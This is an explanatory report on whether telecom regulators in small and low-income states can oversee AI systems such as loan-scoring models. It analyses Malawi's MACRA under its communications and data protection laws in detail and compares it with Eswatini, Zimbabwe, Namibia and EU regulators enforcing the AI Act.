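# Can Telecom Regulators in Small and Low-Income States Oversee AI Systems?

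## What does a telecom regulator do, and what would overseeing an AI system require of it?

A telecom regulator is the public body that licenses and supervises a country's phone and internet operators, and often its broadcasting, post and other digital services. Most date from the 1990s or later, when governments opened state telephone monopolies to private owners and competitors, a change known as liberalisation. Phone companies and their subsidiaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) in services they sell, including loans. Many low-income and small states have no public body with AI as its main job, so the telecom regulator is often the nearest candidate to oversee it.

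### From state monopoly to separate regulator

Until the mid-1980s, governments owned most of the world's phone operators. The same officials ran the network, set prices and decided whether anyone else could offer service. This caused little conflict until a government let in a second company. It then owned one competitor and wrote the rules for both. In *Regulatory Challenges and Opportunities*, the US telecom regulator called conflicts of interest inevitable under this arrangement.

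When members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiated over opening their phone markets in the 1990s, the main supplier in almost every country was a state monopoly, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence*, part of an online handbook for regulators. The negotiators' remedy, set out in the WTO's *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications* (1996), was a regulator "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier" of basic telecom services, whose decisions would treat all companies impartially. Governments would also publish their criteria for granting licences and tell rejected applicants the reasons if asked. A regulator could meet this definition and still take instructions from the minister who held the phone company's shares.

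The World Bank also supported regulation because the former monopoly would probably remain the largest operator for some time, and customers needed protection from its market power. Regulatory institutions alone were not enough. In the Bank's example of the Philippines, a larger country included here only for comparison, the main operator, PLDT, was private, but distorted prices and continued protection of its monopoly left some areas with no service.

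Governments copied the model quickly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, counted 12 countries with a national telecom regulator in 1990 and 101 by the end of 2000. Many of them adopted only part of the reform. *Fast-Tracking Telecommunications Reform in Southern Africa* (Allen, 2003) found regulators in 11 of the region's 14 countries, but only three partial privatisations since those countries had agreed on a common reform policy in 1998. Malawi had a regulator while the state still owned the only fixed-line operator, and Seychelles had a private operator and a competitor but no separate regulator. Allen reported that ministries typically kept much of the authority over the sector, even though the government also owned the fixed-line company.

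### The regulator's ordinary work

ITU's *ICT Regulatory Tracker 2007-2024* (2026), which scores the telecom rules of 194 countries out of 100, is a convenient inventory of what regulators do. Licensing is the foundation. A company needs a licence to run a network, and the licence comes with conditions, such as reaching certain districts by a certain date. The regulator also assigns radio spectrum, the frequencies that phones and broadcasters share, and looks for transmitters that use them without permission. It supervises interconnection, the terms on which one network passes calls to another. A dominant operator could drive a newcomer out of business by charging it heavily for every call its customers make to the dominant network, so regulators commonly require the dominant operator to publish its terms and may control the price.

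The regulator also checks service quality (such as how many calls drop), handles consumer complaints, settles disputes between operators and fines those that break the rules. Many regulators also grant type approval, which is permission to sell a model of phone, radio or network equipment, though ITU leaves this out of its inventory. ITU does ask who is in charge of internet content and IT, so some telecom regulators already have duties beyond networks. None of ITU's 50 indicators concerns AI.

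The ITU score for Somalia, a low-income state, rose from 0 in 2007 to 77.5 in 2024, and the score for Vanuatu, a small state, rose from 16 to 77. ITU compiles the scores largely from what governments report about their own rules, so these increases reflect new laws and mandates and are weak evidence of whether regulators carry out inspections or impose fines. ITU adds that limited capacity and independence, along with unclear mandates, still hold back regulators in many countries.

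Regulators have nonetheless begun to describe AI as part of their future work. In the Digital Regulation Platform's *GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines* (2025), participants in ITU's annual symposium of regulators wrote that their mandates may have to extend to digital platforms, data governance or AI. In remarks published by the ITU (2026), one of its directors listed AI governance among the challenges that need an institutional response. The regulators then endorsed new guidelines, partly about emerging technologies, according to ITU's *Global regulators chart course for resilient and inclusive digital future* (2026). These statements come from people with an interest in a wider remit and do not oblige any government to grant one.

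### Low-income states and small states

The World Bank classifies economies every July by gross national income per person. A state now counts as low-income if that figure was $1,175 or less in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), has 25 low-income economies. Africa has 21, including Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Uganda; the others are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that the group has shrunk from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11%. Togo left it this year mainly because a census cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person without adding to the regulator's budget.

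A small state is formally a country with fewer than 1.5 million people, and the World Bank's *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists 40. The Bank also uses the term loosely for all 50 members of its Small States Forum, according to its *Small States Update* (2025). The ten extra members, including Botswana, Jamaica and Namibia, are somewhat larger. Below, "small state" means one of the 40.

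None of the 25 low-income economies on these lists is among the 40 small states, and only The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau are among the 50 forum members. Nine small states, such as Comoros, Kiribati and Solomon Islands, are one income group above low-income. The other 31 are richer still, and three of those (Cyprus, Estonia and Malta) belong to the European Union and are subject to its 2024 AI Act.

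Small states and low-income states face different difficulties. Tuvalu's government can recruit engineers from a population of roughly ten thousand. Ethiopia, a low-income state, has more than 100 million people, so it has far more graduates and a market that foreign companies might not want to lose, but it has little public money per person.

### A loan-scoring model, and three ways to oversee it

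The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule written by a person, such as refusing anyone with less than six months of records, is not an AI system. The company that builds the system or puts it on the market is the provider, and the company or public body that uses it on customers or citizens is the deployer. European officials address the two separately. In July 2026 the European Commission published transparency guidelines for both, according to GFMA's *AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026), a financial-industry bulletin. An AI audit is an independent examination of one system's data, behaviour or effects that ends in documented findings. A company's assurance about its own product is not an audit, and neither is a survey of how an industry uses AI.

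In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a phone operator in a low-income state owns a subsidiary that runs mobile money, a service for holding and sending money by phone without a bank account. The subsidiary has started to offer small loans, and a customer asks for the equivalent of $20. A model estimates how likely she is to repay, based on mobile-money records of how often she receives money, what balance she keeps and how regularly she buys airtime. If her score clears a cut-off, she receives the loan within seconds. Otherwise, the subsidiary refuses her without giving a reason. A foreign software company, the provider, built the model and runs it on its own servers. The subsidiary is the deployer. The telecom regulator licenses the phone operator, but may license neither the subsidiary nor the software company.

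A regulator could test the loan model on prepared cases before release, or require someone else to. The nearest telecom task is type approval, in which a laboratory tests one handset and the result holds for every identical handset. Test results for the loan model are less reliable, because its provider can retrain it a month later, and a model that predicts well for salaried workers in the capital may do badly for farmers who are paid once a year. A sandbox, which is a limited trial supervised by the regulator, may partly solve this problem. Participants in the 2025 symposium recommended using sandboxes routinely.

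Auditing a system in use means examining what happened to real customers. This resembles service-quality monitoring, in which a regulator compares its own measurements with an operator's figures. A regulator can do much of an audit of the loan model using the subsidiary's records, without access to the model itself.

The regulator could also restrict or ban a use. It might forbid lenders to score people by their contact lists, or require a human check on loans above a certain size. Such a rule works like a licence condition, and the regulator can write it with little knowledge of how the model calculates. It would still need the records to check whether lenders comply.

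### Seven steps

Actual oversight of the loan model would take the regulator through seven steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. Learn that the system exists. A mast is visible and an inspector can measure a radio signal. The customer who asks for a loan sees only a message on her phone. The regulator might hear of the model through a duty to register such systems, a press report or a direct question to every licensee. Complaints are a poor source, because a customer who gets a refusal rarely knows that a model played any part in it.

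2. Have the power to demand information. The operator's licence typically obliges it to hand over traffic figures and accounts, but may oblige the subsidiary to nothing. The regulator needs a provision, in a law or a licence, that covers both the subsidiary and its lending. The central bank may hold that power instead.

3. Obtain the records. The useful file has one line per application: the date, the data that went into the model, the score, the decision, and whether the customer repaid. The regulator also needs to know which version of the model was running. The subsidiary may have kept only the decisions, and the provider may call the rest a trade secret. Richer supervisors struggle here too. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit in May 2026 that names dependence on third parties and the growing opacity of "black-box" models among its members' concerns,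 according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026).

4. Test. Suppose the file covers 10,000 applications, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women, and the subsidiary lent to 3,600 of the men (60%) and 1,600 of the women (40%). The gap alone proves little, since the women may have had thinner or riskier histories. Repayment helps. If 90% of the men who got loans repaid them and 95% of the women did, the subsidiary may have held women to a stricter standard, turning some away who were safer than men it accepted. Even that is not conclusive. Averages hide the borderline cases, so an auditor would compare the men and women who scored just above the cut-off. And nobody knows whether the people who got no loan would have repaid one, short of an experiment in which the subsidiary lends to some of them anyway. The arithmetic takes an afternoon, but choosing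 the right comparison takes training.

5. Reach findings. The regulator has to decide whether the gap breaks a rule, hear the company's answer, and write reasons that would survive an appeal. For dropped calls the licence may set a limit. For a gap in loan approvals there may be no limit anywhere, and the regulator then has to argue from some general duty to treat consumers fairly.

6. Issue an order. The regulator could require a corrected model, a second look at past refusals, or a halt to automatic lending. The order has to reach somebody who can carry it out. The subsidiary can stop using the model but cannot rewrite it. The provider can rewrite it but may have no office in the country.

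7. Check that the company obeys. An inspector can see whether an illegal mast has come down. A corrected loan model calls for a new set of records, months later, once the new loans have fallen due, and a repeat of the whole test. The provider may have issued another version in the meantime.

### Five conditions

A regulator's ability to complete these steps depends on five conditions. The first is legal authority to demand the records and give the order. The second is staff and money, which matter most for the test. The third is its technical record, meaning how well it has supervised equipment and software that others built and ran. Past performance is better evidence of skill than a training plan. The fourth is independence, which is under most strain when the regulator makes its findings, because a minister with a stake in the operator may want them kept quiet. The fifth is leverage, the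 ability to make a company lose something it values, which matters most when the provider is abroad.

In their 2025 guidelines, the regulators asked for three of the five requirements: mandates that can reach AI, sustained spending on people and tools, and political, operational and financial independence. They wrote much less about leverage, beyond advice to act through regional groups. Without leverage, a regulator that has the other three could still get no reply from the company that built the model.

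## Which AI systems does its legal authority reach?

A telecom regulator can demand something from a company about an AI system only if a law covers that company. In Malawi, a low-income state, the Malawi Communications Regulatory Authority (MACRA) enforces two such laws. It licenses phone and internet companies under the *Communications Act* (2016), and the *Data Protection Act 2024* also made it the data protection authority, which enforces rules on the use of personal data. The Communications Act gives MACRA strong powers, mostly over a small number of companies, while the Data Protection Act gives it weaker powers over a very large number of organisations, including lenders, ministries and foreign companies. Neither law has rules specifically for AI, so MACRA can act only where an AI system is part of a communications service or uses personal data.

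The AI already in use falls into four groups, according to who runs it.

- Phone operators use AI to detect fraud, manage traffic and answer customers. Airtel Africa, which controls one of Malawi's main mobile networks, began labelling suspected spam texts with AI in 2025, starting in Nigeria, a larger comparator.
- Lenders score borrowers on their phone and mobile-money records. MTN's MoKash loans in Uganda and Rwanda, both low-income states, depend on this kind of history. A lender that applies a fixed formula falls outside this group.
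- Governments use AI for policing, identity checks and benefits. Police in Kampala, Uganda's capital, have cameras with facial recognition. Togo, then a low-income state, used a model of phone records to choose who received cash aid during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- Foreign companies offer chatbots and social media platforms directly to users, often without an office in the country.

### Why a licence binds only the licensee

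Section 31 of the Communications Act bans anyone from providing electronic communications services without a licence, and a person who does so risks a fine of K5 million (5 million Malawian kwacha) and five years in prison. Companies accept conditions when they take a licence, so the regulator has no such conditions to enforce against a company that needs no licence. An operator's lending subsidiary is a separate company in law, and the operator's licence does not make the subsidiary a licensee.

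Several definitions in the Communications Act keep MACRA's role within communications. A "consumer" is someone who uses broadcasting, postal or electronic communications services, so taking out a loan does not make someone a consumer. Type approval applies to electronic equipment, so it suits a handset but not a scoring model on a server abroad.

MACRA could try to reach the lender through the operator. It can amend a licence in the public interest after giving people at least 30 days to comment. A new condition might allow the operator to share phone records only with lenders that open their scoring files to MACRA. The operator could argue that a communications law does not cover lending and ask the High Court to review the decision. Even if the condition survived, it would bind only the operator, so a lender that refused to cooperate would lose the data without breaking any licence.

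### What the data protection law adds

Section 4 of the Data Protection Act gives the new role to MACRA instead of creating another body. The *Review of the Malawi Data Protection Act 2024* by CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, suggests the aim may have been to save administrative costs. The Act came into force on 3 June 2024, according to Kunchezera's *Malawi opens dialogue on data protection* (2025).

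The Act places duties on data controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and on data processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. In the loan example, the subsidiary is the controller. The foreign software company is a processor because it runs the model on its own servers with the subsidiary's customer data. If it had only sold the subsidiary a program to run on the subsidiary's computers, it would be neither, and the Act would not reach it even though it built the model.

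MACRA's powers under the two laws differ in ways that matter for an audit:

| | Communications Act | Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly licensees; some bans apply to everyone | Controllers and processors, including public bodies and foreign companies that serve people in Malawi |
| Records | Licensees must produce documents about communication services or networks | In an investigation, any person must produce documents and data, unless another law forbids it |
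| Entry to premises | Licensees commit an offence if they obstruct an inspection; search warrants cover misuse of radio frequencies | No express power |
| Orders | Correct the breach, pay compensation, surrender profits, lose the licence | Comply, stop, pay compensation, surrender profits |
| Penalty set by MACRA | A fine with no stated ceiling | Up to K20 million |

A company that ignores an order under Malawi's Data Protection Act, other than an order to pay money, also commits an offence, and a court can fine it up to K50 million. That is about $29,000 at the rate in ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances data protection framework*, which gave K50,000 as about $29 in July 2026. At the same rate, K20 million is about $11,600.

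### The operator's own systems

MACRA's authority is strongest over the systems an operator uses to run its own service. Suppose an operator's fraud detector starts cutting off honest customers because their calling patterns resemble those of fraudsters. The customers can complain, and MACRA can decide disputes between a licensee and its customers. It can demand the relevant documents, order the operator to correct the fault and compensate people, and fine it. It can also suspend or revoke the licence, which would hurt an operator far more than any of the fixed fines.

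Two ordinary telecom rules apply to AI as written. Under the Communications Act, an operator needs MACRA's approval before it sets or changes a price, and prices must be transparent and non-discriminatory. An AI system that quoted each customer a different price for the same data bundle would be hard to reconcile with those rules. MACRA can also require licensees, by public notice, to provide free customer care, including help with faults. A chatbot that replaced the call centre and could not get a fault repaired would arguably break that requirement.

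A system that only predicts traffic and moves capacity between masts may use no personal data. In that case, the Communications Act would be the only basis for oversight. MACRA would judge the system by results such as dropped calls, and would seldom need to examine how it works.

The Act is stricter about how MACRA may monitor operators. MACRA may connect an electronic monitoring system to licensees' networks, but may not use it to monitor the content of communications. To check what an operator's chatbot tells customers, MACRA would therefore have to ask the operator for the logs. In 2011, before the Act, a mobile subscriber named Alick Kimu sued over a system MACRA was buying that could intercept communications. Kainja (2025), in *Surveillance, privacy, and civil society*, reports that the High Court ruled for Kimu because of the potential for abuse.

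### The loan model

Under the Communications Act, MACRA can question the operator about the loan model's inputs more easily than it can question the subsidiary about the model. The Act's definition of electronic communications excludes funds-transfer information that a financial institution stores. Its list of definitions does not include "financial institution", so it is unclear whether a mobile-money company counts as one. The Act is clearer about the operator's airtime and call records. Section 54 forbids a licensee to disclose subscriber information unless another law or a High Court order allows it, and sets a fine of up to K10 million. An operator that passes such records to its subsidiary or to the foreign software company should be able to cite the law that permits it.

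The Data Protection Act applies to the subsidiary directly. Its definition of profiling covers automated processing that evaluates or predicts a person's economic situation or reliability, which includes loan scoring. Before the subsidiary starts profiling, it must assess the risks to customers and send the assessment to MACRA. This requirement is the best way in Malawian law for MACRA to learn that a system exists. But the subsidiary does not need MACRA's approval and can start lending the day after it files. If the provider later retrains the model and the risk changes, the subsidiary must review the risk but has no express duty to send MACRA the result.

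MACRA can ask at any time for the subsidiary's general record of its data processing, which lists purposes, types of data and recipients. An auditor also needs a file with one line for each loan application, which the record does not contain. To get that file, MACRA has to open an investigation, either after a complaint or on reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act or is likely to. It has no clear legal basis for routine audits of lenders it has no reason to suspect. Customers have only 90 days to complain, but evidence that a model is unfair may take longer to appear because it depends on who repays.

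Once an investigation begins, MACRA can order any person to produce documents, give written statements under oath or attend for questioning. It can also require data in machine-readable form. People need not hand over material that another law prohibits them from disclosing, which could matter a great deal if a lender cites banking secrecy. The subsidiary may also have lawfully deleted the file, because the Act forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. MACRA could use its guidelines to tell lenders how long to keep scoring records, but it would have to do so before the dispute.

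The rule on automated decisions is weaker than it looks. Under section 25, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The subsidiary could argue that refusing a $20 loan is not significant enough. It could also rely on the exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's consent. The contract exception is the most convenient for a lender, although MACRA could ask whether an instant decision by computer is necessary or only cheaper. Where an exception applies, the lender must still take "appropriate measures" to protect the customer, but section 25 does not specify human review or an explanation.

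A finding of bias, such as one based on the gap between men and women in the earlier example, would rest mainly on the general duty to process data fairly. The Act's list of sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, although the minister can add categories on MACRA's recommendation. The Act also has no test for when such a gap becomes unfair, so MACRA would have to develop one and defend it in the High Court.

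If MACRA succeeded, it could order the subsidiary to stop using the model, compensate applicants or surrender the profits. The K20 million penalty alone would matter to a small lender, since it is about 11% of the $104,000 lent through the 5,200 loans in the example. For a company with a million such loans, it would be less than 0.1%. The Act sets no limit on the profits a company can be ordered to surrender, and this would be the more serious threat, though MACRA would need enough access to the accounts to work out which profits came from the breach.

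The Act also applies to the provider, because it covers foreign processors that handle data in connection with services offered to people in Malawi. MACRA can therefore issue orders to the provider as well as to the subsidiary. The Act allows personal data to be sent abroad only if the recipient provides adequate protection or an exception such as informed consent applies. The subsidiary would have to justify each transfer, and MACRA can make its own assessment of the protection, so it could question the arrangement even if the provider never replied.

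### Government systems

A ministry that runs an AI system needs no telecom licence for it, so the Communications Act gives MACRA little authority over the system. The Data Protection Act does cover ministries. Public authorities that process personal data must appoint a data protection officer and meet the general duties of data controllers. At a workshop in June 2025, MACRA told government institutions that they were responsible as data controllers, as Manda reported in *MACRA Urges Government to Safeguard Personal Data*.

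Some of the duties are well suited to government AI. A body that plans to monitor public places systematically on a large scale must first carry out an impact assessment and send it to MACRA. That would cover a city-wide network of facial recognition cameras. Fingerprints and facial images are sensitive data, but the conditions for using them are loose. One condition is simply that the processing "is for public interest".

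Individuals have less protection against the state than against a lender. Section 26 allows restrictions on their rights, including the right concerning automated decisions, for purposes such as national security, crime, taxation, public health and social security. These purposes cover most of what a government would use AI for. If Malawi used a model like Togo's to choose who receives cash aid, the right might not apply to a family left out. Kainja says the exemptions are broad enough for state agencies to avoid some data protection requirements in the name of national security.

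On a close reading, however, section 26 of the Data Protection Act covers only the rights of individuals. The duties to process data fairly, keep records, carry out impact assessments and answer an investigation are in other parts of the Act and still apply. But the minister can publish an order exempting any controller from the impact assessment, or whole classes of controllers from registration.

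MACRA could ask a police force for its impact assessment and investigate if there was none. It has no express power to enter a control room and test the cameras. It could impose a penalty of up to K20 million, but that would mostly move public money from one public body to another, so an order to stop would matter more.

Identity systems overlap with MACRA's work. Malawi introduced digital identity cards in 2017, and in 2018 it began enforcing mandatory SIM card registration, which requires operators to record customers' names and identity details. MACRA is responsible for both the registration rules and the protection of the data collected under them.

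### Foreign chatbots and platforms

The licensing system is a poor fit for a foreign chatbot company. Licence applicants must register in Malawi, and electronic communications licensees must have at least 20% local shareholding. Even if MACRA argued that a chatbot was an electronic communications service, a global AI company seems very unlikely to sell a fifth of itself to Malawian investors to comply. Malawi's *Electronic Transactions and Cyber Security Act* (2016) governs online communication and cyber offences. Kainja notes that it gives state authorities broad powers to intercept messages, but authorities would learn very little about how a model behaves from intercepting a user's messages.

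Data protection law reaches further, applying to companies outside Malawi that offer goods or services to people in the country, even free of charge, or monitor their behaviour there. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named Malawian, that person can demand a correction within 14 days and complain to MACRA. But the Act offers no obvious basis for a complaint if the same chatbot gives thousands of people dangerous advice about malaria, because the advice contains no personal data.

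An order would be legally valid, but a maximum penalty of about $11,600 would hardly deter the company. MACRA would then depend on the company's cooperation or on measures against local networks, such as ordering them to block the service.

So far, MACRA has used the Act to pressure users. In August 2026 it warned that people who record and share intimate videos without consent face fines of up to K20 million and prison, according to allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026). The Act could also be useful against AI-generated fake images if the person shown is identifiable. Users might argue that the Act exempts purely personal and household activity, including some social networking. That defence would be weak for a publicly posted video, but a court would have to settle where the exemption ends. The warning also shows how MACRA can respond when the platform is hard to reach but the person sharing the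 video is in Malawi.

### Draft regulations and no reported decision

Registration under the Data Protection Act still depends on regulations, in which the minister has to prescribe the application form and fee. Controllers and processors of "significant importance", broadly those with data on more than 10,000 people in Malawi, may not process that data unless they register. MACRA may attach any terms it considers appropriate to a registration, and may suspend or cancel it if the company breaks them. Registration could therefore work much like a licence for a large lender. For example, MACRA could require the lender to keep a file of scores and decisions, or to report every new version of its model.

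MACRA had two sets of draft regulations by May 2025, one of them on registration, as Kantayeni reported in *MACRA develops framework for Data Protection Act*. The following month, Manda reported a plan to charge large data holders K20 for each person whose data they processed. By July 2026 MACRA had changed its approach, and its *Call for Written Submissions on Proposed Registration Fees for Data Controllers* (2026) proposed annual fees that rise with revenue from K50,000 to K7 million. Ministries, public schools and hospitals would pay K50,000. A lender with a million customers would have paid K20 million under the earlier plan but would pay at most K7 million under the new one.

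The notice also describes a broader duty to register than the Act does, covering anyone who processes data on more than 10,000 residents. In the Act, that threshold applies only to organisations that are based in Malawi or ordinarily operate there, although processing data of significance to the economy, society or security is a separate ground for registration. A foreign chatbot company could use this difference to argue that it does not have to register.

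Companies had until 24 July 2026 to comment on the proposed fees. The fees were to start on 1 September, and businesses objected to the cost, according to *Proposed data fees trigger firms' panic* (Phiri, 2026). The minister does not appear to have issued final regulations by early December. Until that happens, MACRA can still investigate and issue orders, but it lacks a working register of the organisations it is supposed to supervise.

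The Act also gave large controllers and processors six months from June 2024 to adjust, and smaller ones two years, so small lenders have been fully subject to it only since June 2026. MACRA has spent much of that time on training, including sessions for banks and other financial institutions (TechAfrica News, 2025). The training for courier companies came before any enforcement in that sector (ITWeb Africa, *Malawi trains courier operators on data protection*).

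Complaints are rising, which MACRA's head of data protection, Dan Chiwoni, attributed to public awareness, according to Nation Online's *Malawians embrace digital rights, urge accountability* (2026). More complaints would give MACRA more grounds to investigate. Although the law has been in force for two and a half years, there appears to be no published decision by MACRA or the courts on automated decisions or loan models, so it is still unsettled how MACRA would read "fairly" or whether a refused loan is "significant". MACRA must send the results of an investigation to the parties within 30 days but has no duty to publish its findings in each case, so other borrowers with the same lender could remain unaware of them.

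### Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Namibia

Eswatini, a small state, also made its telecom regulator, the Eswatini Communications Commission (ESCCOM), the data protection authority through its Data Protection Act of 2022. ESCCOM can therefore treat a lending subsidiary as a company that handles personal data, whether or not it holds a telecom licence. As in Malawi, this authority depends on the handling of customers' data, so a foreign company that builds a model and hands it over without handling those data is hard to reach.

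Zimbabwe, included here for comparison because it is neither small nor low-income, gave the data protection role to its telecom regulator, the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ), in its Cyber and Data Protection Act of 2021. Regulations issued in 2024 then required organisations that process personal data to obtain a licence from POTRAZ to do so. A mobile lender can therefore become a POTRAZ licensee without running a phone network, which largely removes the obstacle that MACRA faces under its Communications Act. Zimbabwe's law also restricts decisions made purely by automatic processing, so a borrower refused by the loan model would have a specific rule to cite.

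Zimbabwean law is weaker than Malawi's against a foreign provider. It covers a controller established abroad if the controller processes the data using means in Zimbabwe. Malawi's Act covers a foreign company that offers services to people in the country or monitors them. A company that does all its processing on servers abroad could argue that it uses no means in Zimbabwe, and POTRAZ might have to rely on the local lender instead. That argument would fail in Malawi if the company's processing served Malawian borrowers.

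Namibia, slightly too large to be a small state as defined here, took a different approach in 2026 with a draft scheme for supervised trials of AI, or sandboxes. In a sandbox, the regulator can make access to records and test results a condition of taking part, even if it does not suspect a breach. It can also ask the provider to sign the same terms as the deployer. For the loan model, a trial could involve a limited number of loans, a complete file of applications and a check on repayment before the lender offers the service nationally.

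Any voluntary trial is weak because the regulator's authority depends on the company's agreement. A lender has a reason to apply only if the trial offers something it cannot get otherwise, such as temporary relief from a rule or an assurance that it will not face penalties. If no law stops it from launching the model directly, it can decline. A trial also does not cover models that are already deciding who gets a loan, unless the scheme lets the regulator call them in.

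## What does AI supervision take where telecom regulators already do it?

Unlike MACRA in Malawi, some telecom regulators in the European Union have a law written for AI, the AI Act. They also get far more outside help. Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus made their telecom regulators responsible for enforcing the Act, and Germany did the same in July 2026. Only Cyprus is a small state and none of the four is low-income, so they serve here as a best-resourced comparison.

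### Who got the job

The AI Act required each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. These authorities check AI systems already on sale or in use and can order corrections. A state may choose almost any public body. If it names several, it must make one the single point of contact for the public, the European Commission and other states.

Most governments were late. A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 EU member states had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). In March 2026 the European Commission's list still had only eight contact points (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Three of the eight in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* were the telecom regulators of Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus.

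That list is now out of date. By mid-June 2026 nine states had named all the authorities they needed, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the national laws. Germany brings the total to at least ten. The contact point in five of those ten is a telecom regulator, counting Finland's agency, which also covers transport. The Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden had proposed or announced the same choice by June, and Belgium was expected to make it. Of the other two small EU states, Malta chose its Digital Innovation Authority and Estonia had not named anyone.

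### Powers, and the help behind them

A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documents, datasets and source code, monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose fines. Under the Act, it can demand source code only after it has exhausted the provider's documents and data or found them insufficient. Fines for a large company can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. MACRA's maximum data protection penalty is about $11,600.

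The duties on companies matter as much as these powers. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of the loan model will have to manage its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and enter the system in an EU database. The lender will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A provider outside the EU will have to appoint a representative there. A European regulator will therefore start with the provider's name, a contact in the EU and a set of records, whereas MACRA has to open an investigation to get most of those records.

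Even so, providers will usually check their own high-risk systems. The Act requires an independent assessment only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as certain medical devices. For a loan model or a hiring tool, the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to test it.

Regulators in EU states can also get technical help from EU bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, so Lithuania's regulator does not have to test them itself. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can assist national authorities on request, which Pinto sees as a way to give every state equal access to expertise. National authorities meet in a permanent group under the European AI Board, must inform each other of the measures they take, and can propose joint investigations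 with the Commission. MACRA has no seat in any of these bodies.

### The main duties start in December 2027

The EU has postponed the rules that would give these regulators most of their work. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as loan scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July, they will start on 2 December 2027, and duties for high-risk AI built into products will start on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

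Lawmakers explained the delay in the opening paragraphs of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems were all late, which had made compliance harder than expected. Slow preparation by governments in some of the world's richest countries thus helped to delay the rules they were supposed to enforce.

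Regulators already have some rules to enforce. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's telecom regulator. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. European regulators can therefore act against the company that supplies such a tool, whereas MACRA's warning about intimate videos addressed only users.

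The AI Office kept its start date of 2 August 2026 for full enforcement, and the Omnibus gave it a larger role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This moves some of the hardest technical work further from national regulators.

### Lithuania looks for the missing skills

Lithuania's parliament made the Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT) responsible for supervising AI on 14 January 2025, almost seven months before the deadline. In March, RRT began a six-month project with Kurk Lietuvai, a programme that places professionals in public bodies, to find out which skills it and the other authorities would need.

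Kurk Lietuvai's *Mapping the required competences for the EU AI Act–mandated regulatory authorities* says that the designated authorities did not have sufficient skills to evaluate and monitor AI systems, and that it was unclear which Lithuanian industries were building high-risk systems, so nobody knew which skills to develop first. These were reasons for doing the study, not its results, but they come from the regulator's own project.

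The team worked in stages:

- In April it mapped the skills that the Act requires. Authorities need administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who understand matters such as risk management, data governance and technical documentation.
- In May it identified sectors that were building high-risk systems or might be, and compared the skills the authorities had with those they lacked.
- In June and July it analysed the situation in Lithuania and studied practice abroad.
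- In August it wrote guidelines on developing skills in-house or buying them in, and in September it held a public consultation on them.

RRT needed to know which AI systems the country had before it could decide whom to hire, and a telecom regulator anywhere else would face the same problem. The published summary is better evidence for this order of work than for the size of the staff shortage, because it does not give the number of missing staff or rank the gaps.

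In September 2025, eight months after RRT took on AI supervision, Lithuania's Ministry of the Economy and Innovation described dividing the work between RRT and the existing sector authorities as its main challenge.

### Dividing the work

Slovenia's law implementing the EU AI Act, in force since November 2025, names five market surveillance authorities: the telecom regulator AKOS, the Information Commissioner, who handles data protection, the central bank, the insurance supervisor and the Market Inspectorate. According to AKOS's *Supervision of AI systems*, AKOS covers AI used in regulated products such as toys and lifts, in critical infrastructure, in hiring and managing workers, in access to public benefits and in emergency calls. It also covers the transparency rules. Four ministries and the national accreditation service deal with the organisations that test and certify products.

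AKOS is also the contact point, the first stop for small companies and the body responsible for the sandbox that Slovenia must open by August 2027. According to AKOS's *Marko Mišmaš at Corporate Security Days*, its director called this a "strategic shift" because the agency has no classical regulatory role in the field.

Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, the contact point and the body that approves organisations to certify AI systems. This avoids disputes over who is responsible, but a single telecom regulator would need to understand systems as different as toys and hiring software. It would also check products certified by organisations it had approved. Another authority may still supervise the loan model, because the Act makes the national financial authority the default supervisor of regulated financial companies.

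Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, already oversees electricity, gas, post and railways as well as telecoms. Under the final law, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another body. The exceptions are large:

| AI system | Slovenia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
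| Safety systems in phone or power networks | AKOS | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Scoring of loan applicants | Another of the five bodies | BaFin, the financial supervisor, for companies it regulates |
| Deciding who qualifies for public benefits | AKOS | Bundesnetzagentur for federal bodies; state authorities for state bodies |
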